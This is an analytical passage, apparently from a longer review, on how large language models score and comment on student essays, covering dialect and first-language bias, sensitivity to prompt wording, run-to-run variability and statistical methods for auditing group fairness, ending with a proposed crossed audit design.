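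Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts with the same content in the two varieties. On average, the share of yes answers was 77 percentage points lower for the dialect versions when models were asked whether the tone was professional, and 69 points lower when they were asked whether the speaker was educated. The gap was 18 points for questions about intelligence, which don't invite a judgement of the language itself, as questions about tone partly do.

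In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. In the dialect experiment, all 19 showed the opposite bias, by 31 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit. An auditor who only swaps names could find mild favouritism towards Black writers and miss a large penalty for a dialect that many of them use. Label swaps on student essays can't detect this penalty either, because they leave the essay's dialect unchanged.

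The evidence from schoolwork is more encouraging, though limited. Siedahmed and colleagues found 394 maths answers where students used a feature of African American Vernacular English, such as "They be similar". GPT-4o scored the originals and the standardised versions almost identically, at 1.36 and 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −0.13 to 0.09, so a large penalty is unlikely. But the researchers changed only one feature per answer, and most of the standardised versions still contained other non-standard grammar or spelling. The answers were also all in maths, where style had little effect on Llama and Qwen.

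Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers added dialect features to essays and submitted them to GPT-4. The model's scores were slightly less biased than those of human raters. But its comments focused too much on the sentences with dialect features, and its corrections often misidentified parts of speech.

### Telling a model to ignore style

Jadhav and colleagues found that Llama penalized informal essays even when instructed to ignore style. They conclude that such instructions don't work, but they never tested the prompt without them. Llama might then have taken four points off informal essays, which would mean the instructions greatly reduced the penalty.

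Siedahmed and colleagues compared two prompts, the second of which listed four dialect features and told GPT-4o not to grade on them. With the second prompt, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones. The researchers see this as a promising sign for such prompts. But the second prompt also changed the marking criteria. The first required a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks, while the second required only complete and correct work, which could have raised scores for both sets of answers on its own. There was also no significant gap between the two sets' scores for the dialect instruction to reduce.

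In the earlier GPT-4 experiments on essays, a prompt that described the dialect and asked the model to treat the students as writing in their own voice reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that asking for fair ratings of tweets also narrowed the gaps in most cases, but the benefit depended on the exact wording and varied from run to run. Retraining Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score narrowed the gaps for some traits and widened them for others.

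The models in the system that Walsh and Ivan tested check for particular things in an answer, so a general impression of the writing has less room to affect the score. A teacher could similarly ask a model whether each claim in an essay has a reason and an example, instead of asking for an overall mark and adding that spelling doesn't count. This would be easy to test on the 20 informal essays.

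## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

Any effect of rewording a prompt has to be distinguished from run-to-run variation, so we start with how much models' marks vary when the prompt and essay stay the same.

### The same prompt again

Rony and Tan had six models mark 26 essays by business students five times each, and summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

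ICC = variance between essays ÷ (variance between essays + variance between runs)

If the essays' typical marks have a variance of 9, and repeated marks for one essay have a variance of 1, the ICC is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. An ICC of 1 means every run gives the same marks, while an ICC near 0 means a mark depends almost entirely on the run.

The ICC was about 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, about 0.75 for GPT-4o, and around 0.5 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was lower still for Llama 3.1 70B, and below 0.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the stricter of two versions of the measure.

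Even a fairly steady model would have a low ICC if all 26 essays deserved roughly the same mark, because there would be little variance between essays. Rony and Tan therefore also calculated a repeatability coefficient, which is 2.77 times the standard deviation of repeated marks. Two runs should differ by less than this 95 percent of the time. The coefficient was 8.5 marks for GPT-4o mini, the steadiest of the six models, and 12.6 for GPT-4.

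Current models give much steadier scores. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 165 psychology assignments five times. The ICCs were between 0.968 and 0.999, and the number of assignments that changed degree class between runs ranged from one with the steadiest model to 22 with the least steady. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.991 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 435 geometry exams, though only 49 percent of students got exactly the same total in all four runs. For comparison, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which ChatGPT's ICCs on essays ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

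Corsi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the models almost always picked the most likely next word. Chatbots normally run at a higher temperature, so teachers will probably see more variation than the study found. These figures also cover only scores, and comments may vary more.

In *ChatGPT as a Stable and Fair Tool for Automated Essay Scoring*, García-Varela, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) used ordinary chat windows, as a teacher would, to have ChatGPT-4o grade one marketing student's answer in ten separate chats. Without a rubric, it used five or six criteria each time, but the criteria differed between chats and the grades varied. With the teacher's rubric, it applied all five criteria in every chat, but it also added one of its own, "justification".

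The researchers got the same grade in all ten chats only after they added definitions, sample answers for each possible score and a fixed output format. They also wrote a temperature of 0.1 into the prompt, which probably had no effect because a chat message can't normally change that setting. Some other students still got inconsistent grades with the new prompt, so the researchers added tables of yes-or-no questions and kept revising until each of ten students got a consistent grade across five chats.

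Between 12 and 13 February 2025, OpenAI updated the model, and several of the ten students then got different grades from the same prompt. When the researchers extended the test to 20 students, only 12 got the same grade in every chat. An auditor who tried one wording before the update and another after it could easily have blamed the wording for the change in grades.

In the paper's title, "fair" means that identical answers get identical grades. García-Varela and colleagues did not compare groups of students, and consistency wouldn't rule out demographic bias, since a model that always took three points off later learners of English would be consistent.

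### Twenty-seven prompts for the same essays

To find out which parts of a prompt affect marks, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, a shorter paper from June 2026, wrote three versions of each of three parts:

| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | Summary of what each grade requires | Full rubric |
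| Calibration | None | How common each grade is (for example, about 25 percent of essays get a First) | The same, plus a warning that language models bunch their marks near the average |
| Strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity separately, then give one mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then pick a mark within it |

Combining them in every possible way gives 27 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used all 27 to mark 153 psychology essays from three UK universities, on the usual UK scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with human marks using the root-mean-square error:

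RMSE = √[mean of (model mark − human mark)²]

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one mark that is 10 points off counts as much as four that are 5 points off.

Each model had 27 RMSEs, one per prompt. The researchers calculated how much of the variance among them each part of the prompt explained, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Part of the prompt | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
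| Criteria | Not significant | Not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Calibration | 24% (3–48) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Strategy | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | Not significant |

These percentages overstate the importance of the wording because they are shares of the differences between prompts, which were small for GPT. In the longer paper, GPT's RMSE across all three universities ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5, while Claude's ranged from 10.5 to 11.7 and Gemini's from 8.6 to 11.9. A stricter test in that paper found no significant effect of any part of the prompt on GPT's accuracy.

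The June paper also gives the best and worst results at each university:

| University | Lowest RMSE | Highest RMSE | Gap | RMSE if every essay got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 5.1 | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 4.2 | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 3.8 | 7.02 |

The worst combinations did worse than giving every essay the average mark. But the gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 points are upper bounds on the effect of choosing a good prompt, because Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst results after seeing them, and some of these were extreme partly by luck. If 27 prompts were equally good but their measured RMSEs varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the lowest RMSE would still be about two points below the highest on average.

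The samples were also small. At University A, the best combination put 20 of 27 essays (74.1 percent) in the right degree class, and the worst put 13 (48.1 percent).

The paper doesn't mention that the best and worst results at every university came from different models, so the gap also includes differences between models, such as Gemini and Claude. The ranges for single models in the longer paper, from 0.7 to 3.3 points, are a better guide to the effect of wording alone.

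In the longer paper, common advice about prompts often did not help. Adding the full rubric helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models how common each grade was reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini, but only made GPT harsher. Warning the models about bunching marks helped none of them. The best prompts at one university were not reliably the best at another, though this may be noise because there were so few essays at each.

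### Lower marks or a wider gap?

RMSE shows how far a model's marks are from human marks. It doesn't show whether they are further off for one group than for another. Take three invented wordings, and suppose that half the students are native speakers, half are later learners, and the first wording reproduces the human marks exactly:

| Wording | Native speakers' average | Later learners' average | Group gap | RMSE |
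|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: matches the human marks | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| B: takes 3 points off everyone | 62 | 62 | 0 | 3.0 |
| C: takes 3 points off later learners | 65 | 62 | −3 | 2.1 |

Wording B produces equally severe marks for both groups, while wording C creates a gap that disadvantages later learners. Wording C has the lower RMSE because half of its marks are exactly right, so choosing between the two on accuracy alone would favor C despite the gap.

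Neither paper by Corsi and colleagues breaks down the marks by student group, so we can't tell whether any of their 27 prompts resembled wording C. The same is true of the next two experiments, which also measured scores.

In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o score ten US history essays with an official rubric, an affirming version and a version that focused on deficits. On a scale from 0 to 6, the models' scores were 0.2 points above human scores with the affirming version and 1.2 points below with the deficit version.

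Pol and Xie required the versions of the prompt to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.95, but embeddings can miss differences in meaning, so the versions may have differed in more than tone. For example, "award the point if the thesis is clear" and "withhold the point unless the thesis is clear" amount to the same rule, but the second might make a model or a human grader stricter about borderline cases.

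The loss may also have been uneven, though ten essays are far too few to tell. With the deficit version, Gemini lowered the scores of middling essays about four times as often as GPT-4o did. If a harsh rubric mostly lowers the scores of middling essays, a group that writes more of them will lose more on average, even if the model has no information about who wrote each essay.

Kucia and colleagues used much larger samples. What they call bias is a scoring offset, and the effect of their longer prompt on Llama 3.1 70B's offset depended on the set of essays:

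| Essays | Scale | Offset, short prompt | Offset, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school essays (ASAP 2.0) | 1–6 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| English learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 1–5 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| Essays in English as a foreign language (DREsS) | 1–5 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

The long prompt made Llama more generous to US school students in general and harsher on people learning English. This resembles wording C, but the sets of essays also differ in their writing tasks, human raters and criteria. Llama gave the US school essays one overall score, while it scored the other two sets on several traits at once. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

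The scores for separate traits fit that explanation better than an increased penalty for learners' English. On the ELLIPSE essays, the long prompt left the offset for grammar almost unchanged (−1.04 with the short prompt, −0.95 with the long one) but made the offset for cohesion, or how well the parts of the text connect, much worse (from −0.12 to −0.55). A proper test would need both groups in one set of essays, with the same task and the same criteria.

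### When wording changes the spread of scores

The long prompt raised Llama's average score on the US school essays by a third of a point. It also spread the scores out, increasing their standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human figure of 1.01. A wording that stretches all scores by a quarter also widens any existing gap between two groups' averages by a quarter.

Part of the change may come from the format of Llama's scores. With the short prompt, Llama must have given some scores between whole numbers, even though the prompt specified steps of 1.0. It matched the human score exactly for only 17.4 percent of essays, yet its average error was 0.73 points. If all its scores had been whole numbers, the other 82.6 percent would each have been off by at least one point, and the average error would have been at least 0.83.

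In the longer paper by Corsi and colleagues, all three models bunched their marks closely together. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. If the same held for group averages, a group that human markers placed 6 points behind would be less than 2 points behind in the model's marks. An auditor who looked only at the model's marks would see a small gap, while one who subtracted the human marks would see leniency towards the weaker group. Neither result would mean that the model had reacted to anyone's identity, and a prompt that reduced the bunching would change both.

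Wording could also change a group gap by changing b, the points that a model gives for readability. The longer paper has some evidence that the models reward something like readability. The researchers measured 33 features of 608 assignments, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and combined them into six components. The component for sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' averaged marks but was almost unrelated to human marks.

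The effect was modest. Judging by the paper's variance figures, an assignment one standard deviation higher on this component got slightly less than one extra mark out of 100. The component mixes several measures, so we can't tell how much readability itself contributed. Better students might also write more complex sentences, but if that explained the effect, we would expect human marks to rise with the component too.

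This analysis used only one prompt per model. GPT and Gemini were prompted to judge each criterion separately, which could well increase the reward for readable sentences if clarity is among the criteria. In the invented example where the later learners' essays were one unit less readable and b was 0.4, doubling b would widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 points with no change in how the model treats identity. Corsi and colleagues have published the marks from every prompt and the essay features, so someone could check whether b depends on the wording.

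### Group differences in other tasks

Researchers outside education have directly tested whether rewording a prompt changes a group difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. Only the applicants' names varied. For part of the hiring test, they repeated the requests with two paraphrases of the instructions.

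Paraphrasing the prompt changed the racial gap by only −0.01 and −0.02 points on a five-point scale when the researchers compared similar applications. The paraphrases had at first seemed to reverse the gap, putting Black applicants 0.32 points behind, because the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. Even with the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the comparison group.

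The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two changes run from −0.07 to 0.06 and from −0.08 to 0.04, so a large effect of these paraphrases is unlikely. But the gap was already small with the original wording. The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher than White ones, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both intervals include a change large enough to eliminate this gap. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the original gap is large.

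Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, show why the effect of wording should be compared with run-to-run variation. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. In 17.1 percent of cases, a model changed its answer at least once. On a smaller set, answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases across three wordings and in 6.3 percent across three repeats of an identical question. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore probably run-to-run variation. The remaining effect still mattered, because the share of stereotypes that a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings.

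Rewording usually changes the size of a measured bias more than its direction. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three wordings, but all the models' scores stayed in the stereotyped direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measures how often revealing who a person is shifts models' decisions in moral dilemmas for or against that person. The imbalance between shifts for and against the person persisted with three other wordings.

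A developer could train a model to look unbiased on the exact wording of a published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in GPT-6 Luna, which had a bias score near zero when rating places on qualities such as their residents' intelligence. The researchers reworded the prompt and changed the rating scale, and found no sign that the original version gave unusually low bias. Luna's intelligence ratings tended to be lower for places with higher infant mortality in every version except one that reversed the scale.

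*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* is the main exception. Minimal edits to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or even reversed the measured gender bias of six open models. But in the paper's main experiment, the edits changed the question rather than paraphrasing it. One version asked for the word that comes to mind on hearing a physical attribute, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind, so it isn't surprising that the answers differed.

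Teachers probably differ more in what they ask for than in how they phrase the same request. One might write "Please give feedback" and another "please be strict about grammar." A group whose essays contain more errors will tend to do worse under the second prompt.

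## Comparisons of real essays across student groups

Researchers have a model score or comment on real essays by writers whose sex, race or first language they know, then compare the results across groups. They usually also account for the scores that human raters gave. This method keeps the differences between groups' writing that label swaps and rewrites deliberately remove. A prompt that stresses grammar can widen a gap between groups only if such differences exist.

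Comparing real essays across student groups is the design closest to what happens in schools, but it is the worst for identifying what causes a gap in feedback. The groups' essays can differ in readability, spelling, length and content quality, so the raw gap combines the effects of those differences with t, the reaction to the group itself.

Few essay collections include the information necessary for these comparisons. PERSUADE 2.0, the source of the Stanford experiment's essays, has more than 25,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 topics. Each has a human score from 1 to 6, and many also include the writer's sex, race and first-language background. ASAP 2.0 has about 24,000 essays and records race, sex, economic disadvantage and whether the student is an English learner.

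### The best writers lost the most

Johnson and Zhang (2024) report in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* that GPT-4o, compared with human raters, marked Asian American students down more than white, Black and Hispanic students. According to The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft, GPT-4o scored 13,121 PERSUADE essays without seeing any graded examples and gave an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave 3.7. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap for white, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points.

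The Asian American students were also the best writers in the collection, and that alone could explain why GPT-4o lowered their scores more than other students'. GPT-4o gave only three 6s, while the human raters gave 732, and it gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had given a 5. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall mean in the human scores and 0.4 points above it in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o would produce this result if it added two thirds of a point for each extra point from the humans, whoever wrote the essay. That would shrink differences between essays by a third, which would not be unusual, since the models in Corsi and colleagues' longer paper shrank differences between assignments by more than two thirds.

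Asian American students would still lose out, but showing GPT-4o essays that deserve a 6 might help.

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, did show it examples. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays with that score. On about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o's average for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. The examples may have removed the penalty, but the essays were different too. Human raters gave a 6 to only 0.61 percent of ASAP 2.0 essays, compared with 5.6 percent of Johnson and Zhang's, so there were far fewer top scores to lose. (GPT-4o gave no 6s at all this time.)

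Burleigh and colleagues call the bias minimal, but most of their tests compare GPT-4o's raw average scores across student groups, which can't show whether there is bias. GPT-4o scored Asian and Pacific Islander students well above Black students (d = 0.71), and so did the human raters. The researchers recommend comparing essays of equal quality instead.

### Matching on human scores

The usual way to do that is to compare essays with the same human score. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, set out three measures for this kind of audit. All of them start from the error, which is the model's score minus the human score:

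- Overall score accuracy: does the size of the squared error depend on the group?
- Overall score difference: does the error itself depend on the group?
- Conditional score difference: does the error depend on the group among people with the same human score?

For the conditional difference, the auditor fits this regression:

error = α(h) + γG

G marks the group as before, and α(h) is the average error for native speakers with human score h. The number of points that later learners gain or lose at a given human score is γ. Loukina and colleagues report the result as a share of variance:

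conditional score difference = R²(human score and group) − R²(human score alone)

R² is the share of the variation in the errors that a regression explains. ETS, which runs the TOEFL, publishes code for the calculation. *Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*, by Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, treats each human score as a separate category, so the regression can handle bunching of any shape.

Here is an invented example in which the model bunches its scores and also takes 0.2 points off later learners:

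| Human score | Native speakers' average model score | Later learners' average model score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Suppose three quarters of the native speakers have a human score of 5 and the rest have a 3, while the proportions are reversed for later learners. The average error is then −0.45 for native speakers and −0.35 for later learners. An auditor comparing these averages would report that the model favours later learners by 0.1 points. Matching on human scores gives the correct γ of −0.2.

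The same reversal appeared in real data when Loukina and colleagues tested an automated scorer for spoken English on six groups of test-takers. Relative to human scores, the scorer rated German speakers 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers. But among test-takers with equal human scores, it rated German speakers 0.16 points higher than Spanish speakers.

They also built a fake scorer by adding random noise to the human scores, so it could not have reacted to anyone's first language. It still under-scored German speakers by 0.13 standard deviations and over-scored Japanese speakers by 0.11. ETS researchers normally treat anything above 0.1 as a cause for concern. These gaps arose because the German speakers had the highest human scores and the Japanese speakers the lowest, and an imprecise scorer pulls high and low scores towards the middle. The conditional score difference correctly showed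 no effect of first language.

### When the human scores are wrong

Matching works in that simulation because the human scores are correct by construction, but real raters can be biased. Suppose two essays both deserve a 4, but raters give the later learner's essay 3.7 because they dislike its phrasing. A model that copies the raters' scores would have a γ of zero, while a model that gives both essays a 4 would seem to favour later learners by 0.3 points.

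*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (2026) proposes that a model's average score should match the human average in every group. If the human raters are prejudiced against a group, a model would have to reproduce that prejudice to meet this standard, so a fair model would fail.

In Johnson and Zhang's analysis, neither the raters nor GPT-4o knew the students' race, so they could not have reacted to a racial label. They could still have reacted to dialect or awkward phrasing in the essays. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) test human scores for bias as well as automated ones, so they don't have to assume the raters are unbiased, but their data come from a speaking test.

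Even unbiased raters cause a problem if they are inconsistent. Part of any human score is luck, and an essay from a strong group that got a middling score is more likely to have been unlucky. If r is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, and is the same in both groups, then:

expected quality = r × human score + (1 − r) × group average

If two groups average human scores of 4 and 3, and the reliability of those scores (r) is 0.7, essays scored 3.5 have an expected quality of 3.65 in the stronger group and 3.35 in the weaker one. A model that judged quality perfectly would score these essays 0.3 points higher on average when they came from the stronger group, and an auditor would call that bias. An r of 0.7 is realistic, since two raters' scores correlated at 0.66 in Loukina and colleagues' data.

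### Eleven first languages

Inconsistent raters matter for the largest comparison by first language, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. John Maurice Gayed trained Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on 480 scored essays. The trained model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages, on eight writing tasks that were not in its training data.

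The public TOEFL data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared essays within bands. The model gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages in every band, by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

He checked whether the training essays could explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers severely and Spanish speakers slightly generously. He did not control for readability, length or errors.

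He gives two possible explanations. The model may react to features of writing that come from the first language and that the TOEFL isn't meant to judge. Or the European essays may really be better than the East Asian ones within each band, because a band is so wide. His figures for each language can help to decide between them:

| First language | Essays that human raters put in the high band (%) | Model's offset within bands (standard deviations) |
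|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2 | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4 | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8 | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6 | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8 | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5 | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5 | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0 | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0 | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1 | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1 | −0.34 |

The two columns correlate at 0.94. The model was generous to groups that write well and harsh on groups that don't, and geography made little further difference. Hindi speakers did about as well as French speakers, and Italian speakers gained no advantage from being European. Wide bands or inconsistent raters would each produce this pattern even without bias.

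If the true scores in each region follow a bell curve that fits the published band percentages, European-language writers in the medium band should average about 0.1 points more than East Asian writers, because more of them are near the top of the band. The expected gap grows to about 0.2 if 20 to 30 percent of the variation in human scores is due to chance. The gap in the model's scores was 0.33. The same calculation for the low and high bands leaves slightly less than 0.1 points unexplained. This estimate is rough and assumes that the model doesn't bunch its scores together, though it does to some extent. It suggests that at least half of the apparent bias could be an artefact of the human scores, but that some of it probably isn't.

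Gayed also cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a trained version of GPT-3.5 scored essays from four of the same language groups. It scored all four groups higher than human raters did, with the largest difference for German speakers. That study did not match essays on human scores, so bunching should have lowered the German speakers' scores. This makes their advantage harder to explain away, although the model had been trained on essays from the same collection.

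### Essays that look non-native

A model must detect a writer's first language before it can penalise them for it. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o could detect this and whether detection went along with worse scoring. They describe PERSUADE as having over 25,000 essays, but GPT-4o scored 5,592 for their analysis, 561 of them by non-native speakers.

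In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's sex, guessed whether they were a native speaker, and scored the essay. It nearly always declined to guess the sex, and its scores for boys and girls differed negligibly. It almost always guessed the language background and was right 82 percent of the time on average, but 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, which makes that accuracy less impressive than it sounds. On one topic, summer projects, only 26 of 875 writers were non-native, yet GPT-4o guessed wrong about 115 times, so it must have mistaken at least 89 native speakers for non-native ones.

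The researchers then ran a regression on the scoring errors, with N = 1 for non-native writers and C = 1 when GPT-4o had guessed correctly:

error = 0.457 − 0.084N − 0.163C + 0.502NC

The last coefficient is the basis for their main conclusion, that scoring errors for non-native speakers increase when GPT-4o recognises them. The equation is easier to read as four averages:

| Writer | GPT-4o's guess | Average error |
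|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 0.294 |
| Native | Non-native | 0.457 |
| Non-native | Native | 0.373 |
| Non-native | Non-native | 0.712 |

(The second and third rows include a few essays for which GPT-4o wouldn't guess.)

The errors are signed, since some averages for single topics are negative, but the paper doesn't say which direction is positive. So 0.712 could mean that GPT-4o scored these students 0.7 points below the human raters or 0.7 above. Bunching normally raises weak essays relative to human scores, which should help non-native writers. Matching on human scores removes that help from the comparison, so it should make a bonus look smaller and a penalty look bigger. Among writers whom GPT-4o classified correctly, language background explained 5.5 percent of the variance in the errors before matching and 9.3 percent after. This increase fits a penalty, so non-native writers were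 probably under-scored.

The size of the penalty is also in doubt because the overall regression pools six topics. Two thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, compared with 22 percent of the native speakers, and errors on that topic were unusually large for everyone, so topic is a confound. Among correctly classified writers, the pooled gap between non-native and native speakers is 0.42 points. Within single topics, it ranges from −0.21 to +0.37. Weighting the topics by their numbers of non-native writers gives an average gap of only 0.16, so differences in topic account for more than half of the pooled gap.

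The table shows that errors were also larger for native speakers whom GPT-4o took for non-native. On distance learning, their average error was 1.08, compared with 0.93 for non-native writers whom it recognised as non-native. The remaining error there evidently depends more on what the essay looks like than on who wrote it.

That fits two explanations equally well. GPT-4o may classify the writer of an awkward essay as non-native and mark the essay down for that reason. Or it may mark down awkward sentences regardless of who wrote them, and also use them to infer the writer's background when asked. Non-native writers who passed as native were probably the most fluent, so comparing them with the other non-native writers partly compares fluency. Yang and colleagues did not control for grammar errors or readability. Doing so would help, but it would not distinguish the two explanations conclusively,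 because awkwardness can itself be a cue to identity.

Their data could also show whether prompt wording changes the score gap between groups, which nobody has properly tested on essays. They ran every request with five paraphrased prompts but averaged the five scores. Calculating the gap separately for each paraphrase would take little extra work.

### What models reward and human raters don't

A model can score a group of students lower than human raters do if it gives more weight than they do to a feature on which groups differ. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in 5,269 essays scored by six GPT and Llama models. Two human raters agreed with each other far more than any model agreed with them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans reached 0.72 on one set of school essays and the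 best model reached 0.30.

Human scores rose steeply with an essay's length. Readability, which the researchers measured with a formula related to Flesch-Kincaid, hardly varied between essays with low and high human scores, so human raters seem to give it little weight, at least on these essays. If a model rewards readability, as Corsi and colleagues' longer paper suggests, matching essays on human scores will not remove the effect, and an auditor could mistake the effect of a readability gap between groups for the model's reaction to the group itself.

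Mathew and colleagues conclude that models overrate short, underdeveloped essays and underrate long ones with minor errors. Bunching must explain part of this, because short essays tend to get low human scores, and a model that avoids extreme scores will overrate them regardless of how it weighs length. The evidence on errors comes mainly from reading essays that models and humans scored very differently. A grammar checker found at least one mistake in every essay with a top human score, so there were no flawless top essays for comparison. Still, the experiments that added grammar errors to essays make the conclusion about errors believable. If it is correct, models would underrate later learners who write long, thoughtful essays with many small mistakes, though the study had no data on student groups.

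Vocabulary and grammar can create group differences even when group membership isn't an input to the scorer. The speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested used 77 features of delivery, vocabulary and grammar. Among people with equal human scores, first language explained about 3 percent of the variation in a typical feature and 11 percent in the worst. Dropping the 43 features above 3 percent halved the conditional score difference, from 0.062 to 0.030. The scorer's correlation with human scores fell only modestly, from 0.71 to 0.67, but a teacher using GPT-4o can't delete features this way.

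Different scorers can favour opposite groups. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater, an older ETS system, gave TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. Some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which the software scored highly but human raters recognised as off-topic. Gayed's model, however, scored Korean and Chinese speakers severely, so a finding about one system is a poor guide to how another will score the same groups.

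### Studies that found no difference

Rodrigues and colleagues found that GPT-4 was lenient but even-handed between groups of students. It was also consistent across subjects and across the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks questions from recalling facts to more demanding kinds of thinking. But they studied short answers, which leave less room for differences in style than essays do, so the results may not apply to essays.

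Many other studies are too small for a null result to mean much. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (2026), a review of research on second-language learners, found only nine studies that compared subgroups, with a median of 34 people per group. Two groups of that size give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.7 or more, and most of the gaps in Gayed's table are smaller. None of the nine studies compared dialect groups. Four examined whether scores were equally accurate for different groups. Two of these found no significant differences, and two found that models marked weaker learners more or less severely than others.

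Almost all of this evidence concerns scores rather than comments. *Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* (Akinwumi and Qian, 2026) compared GPT's comments on spelling errors across first languages and found no significant difference in their length. But the study had only 32 comments across all the groups, and some first languages appeared only at certain proficiency levels. There still seems to be no large comparison of comments on real essays matched on human scores.

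## How to design an audit that separates these effects

None of the studies described so far varied the description of the student, the wording of the prompt and the style of the essay in the same experiment. An audit that varied all three could separate most of their effects. Suppose a school district is considering a tool that scores essays from 1 to 6 and comments on them, and wants to know whether the tool treats English learners differently.

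The district first has to choose between asking whether the tool reacts to the English learner label itself (t in the earlier equation) and asking whether English learners get worse feedback for whatever reason. A label swap answers the first question. For the second, the auditor has to submit real essays by both groups just as the tool would normally receive them. (The choice of question also settles whether to adjust for readability.)

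The auditor should write down the question, the main outcome and the main comparison before collecting any data, because an audit like this produces dozens of gaps and some will look impressive by chance.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every version of one ingredient meets every version of the others. For the district, the ingredients might be:

| Ingredient | Versions |
|---|---|
| Essays | 300 real ones, 100 each from the least, middle and most readable thirds of a larger collection |
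| Style | The original, a plain rewrite and a formal rewrite |
| Sentence about the student | None, English learner, native speaker and two placebo labels |
| Prompt | Ten paraphrases of the same request |
| Runs | Two of each |

Half the essays in each third should be by English learners. Otherwise the least readable essays would mostly be theirs, and the auditor could hardly tell the effect of readability from the effect of the group. To answer the district's second question, the auditor has to weight the essays back to their real proportions, because a sample balanced on readability leaves out any disadvantage that comes from readability.

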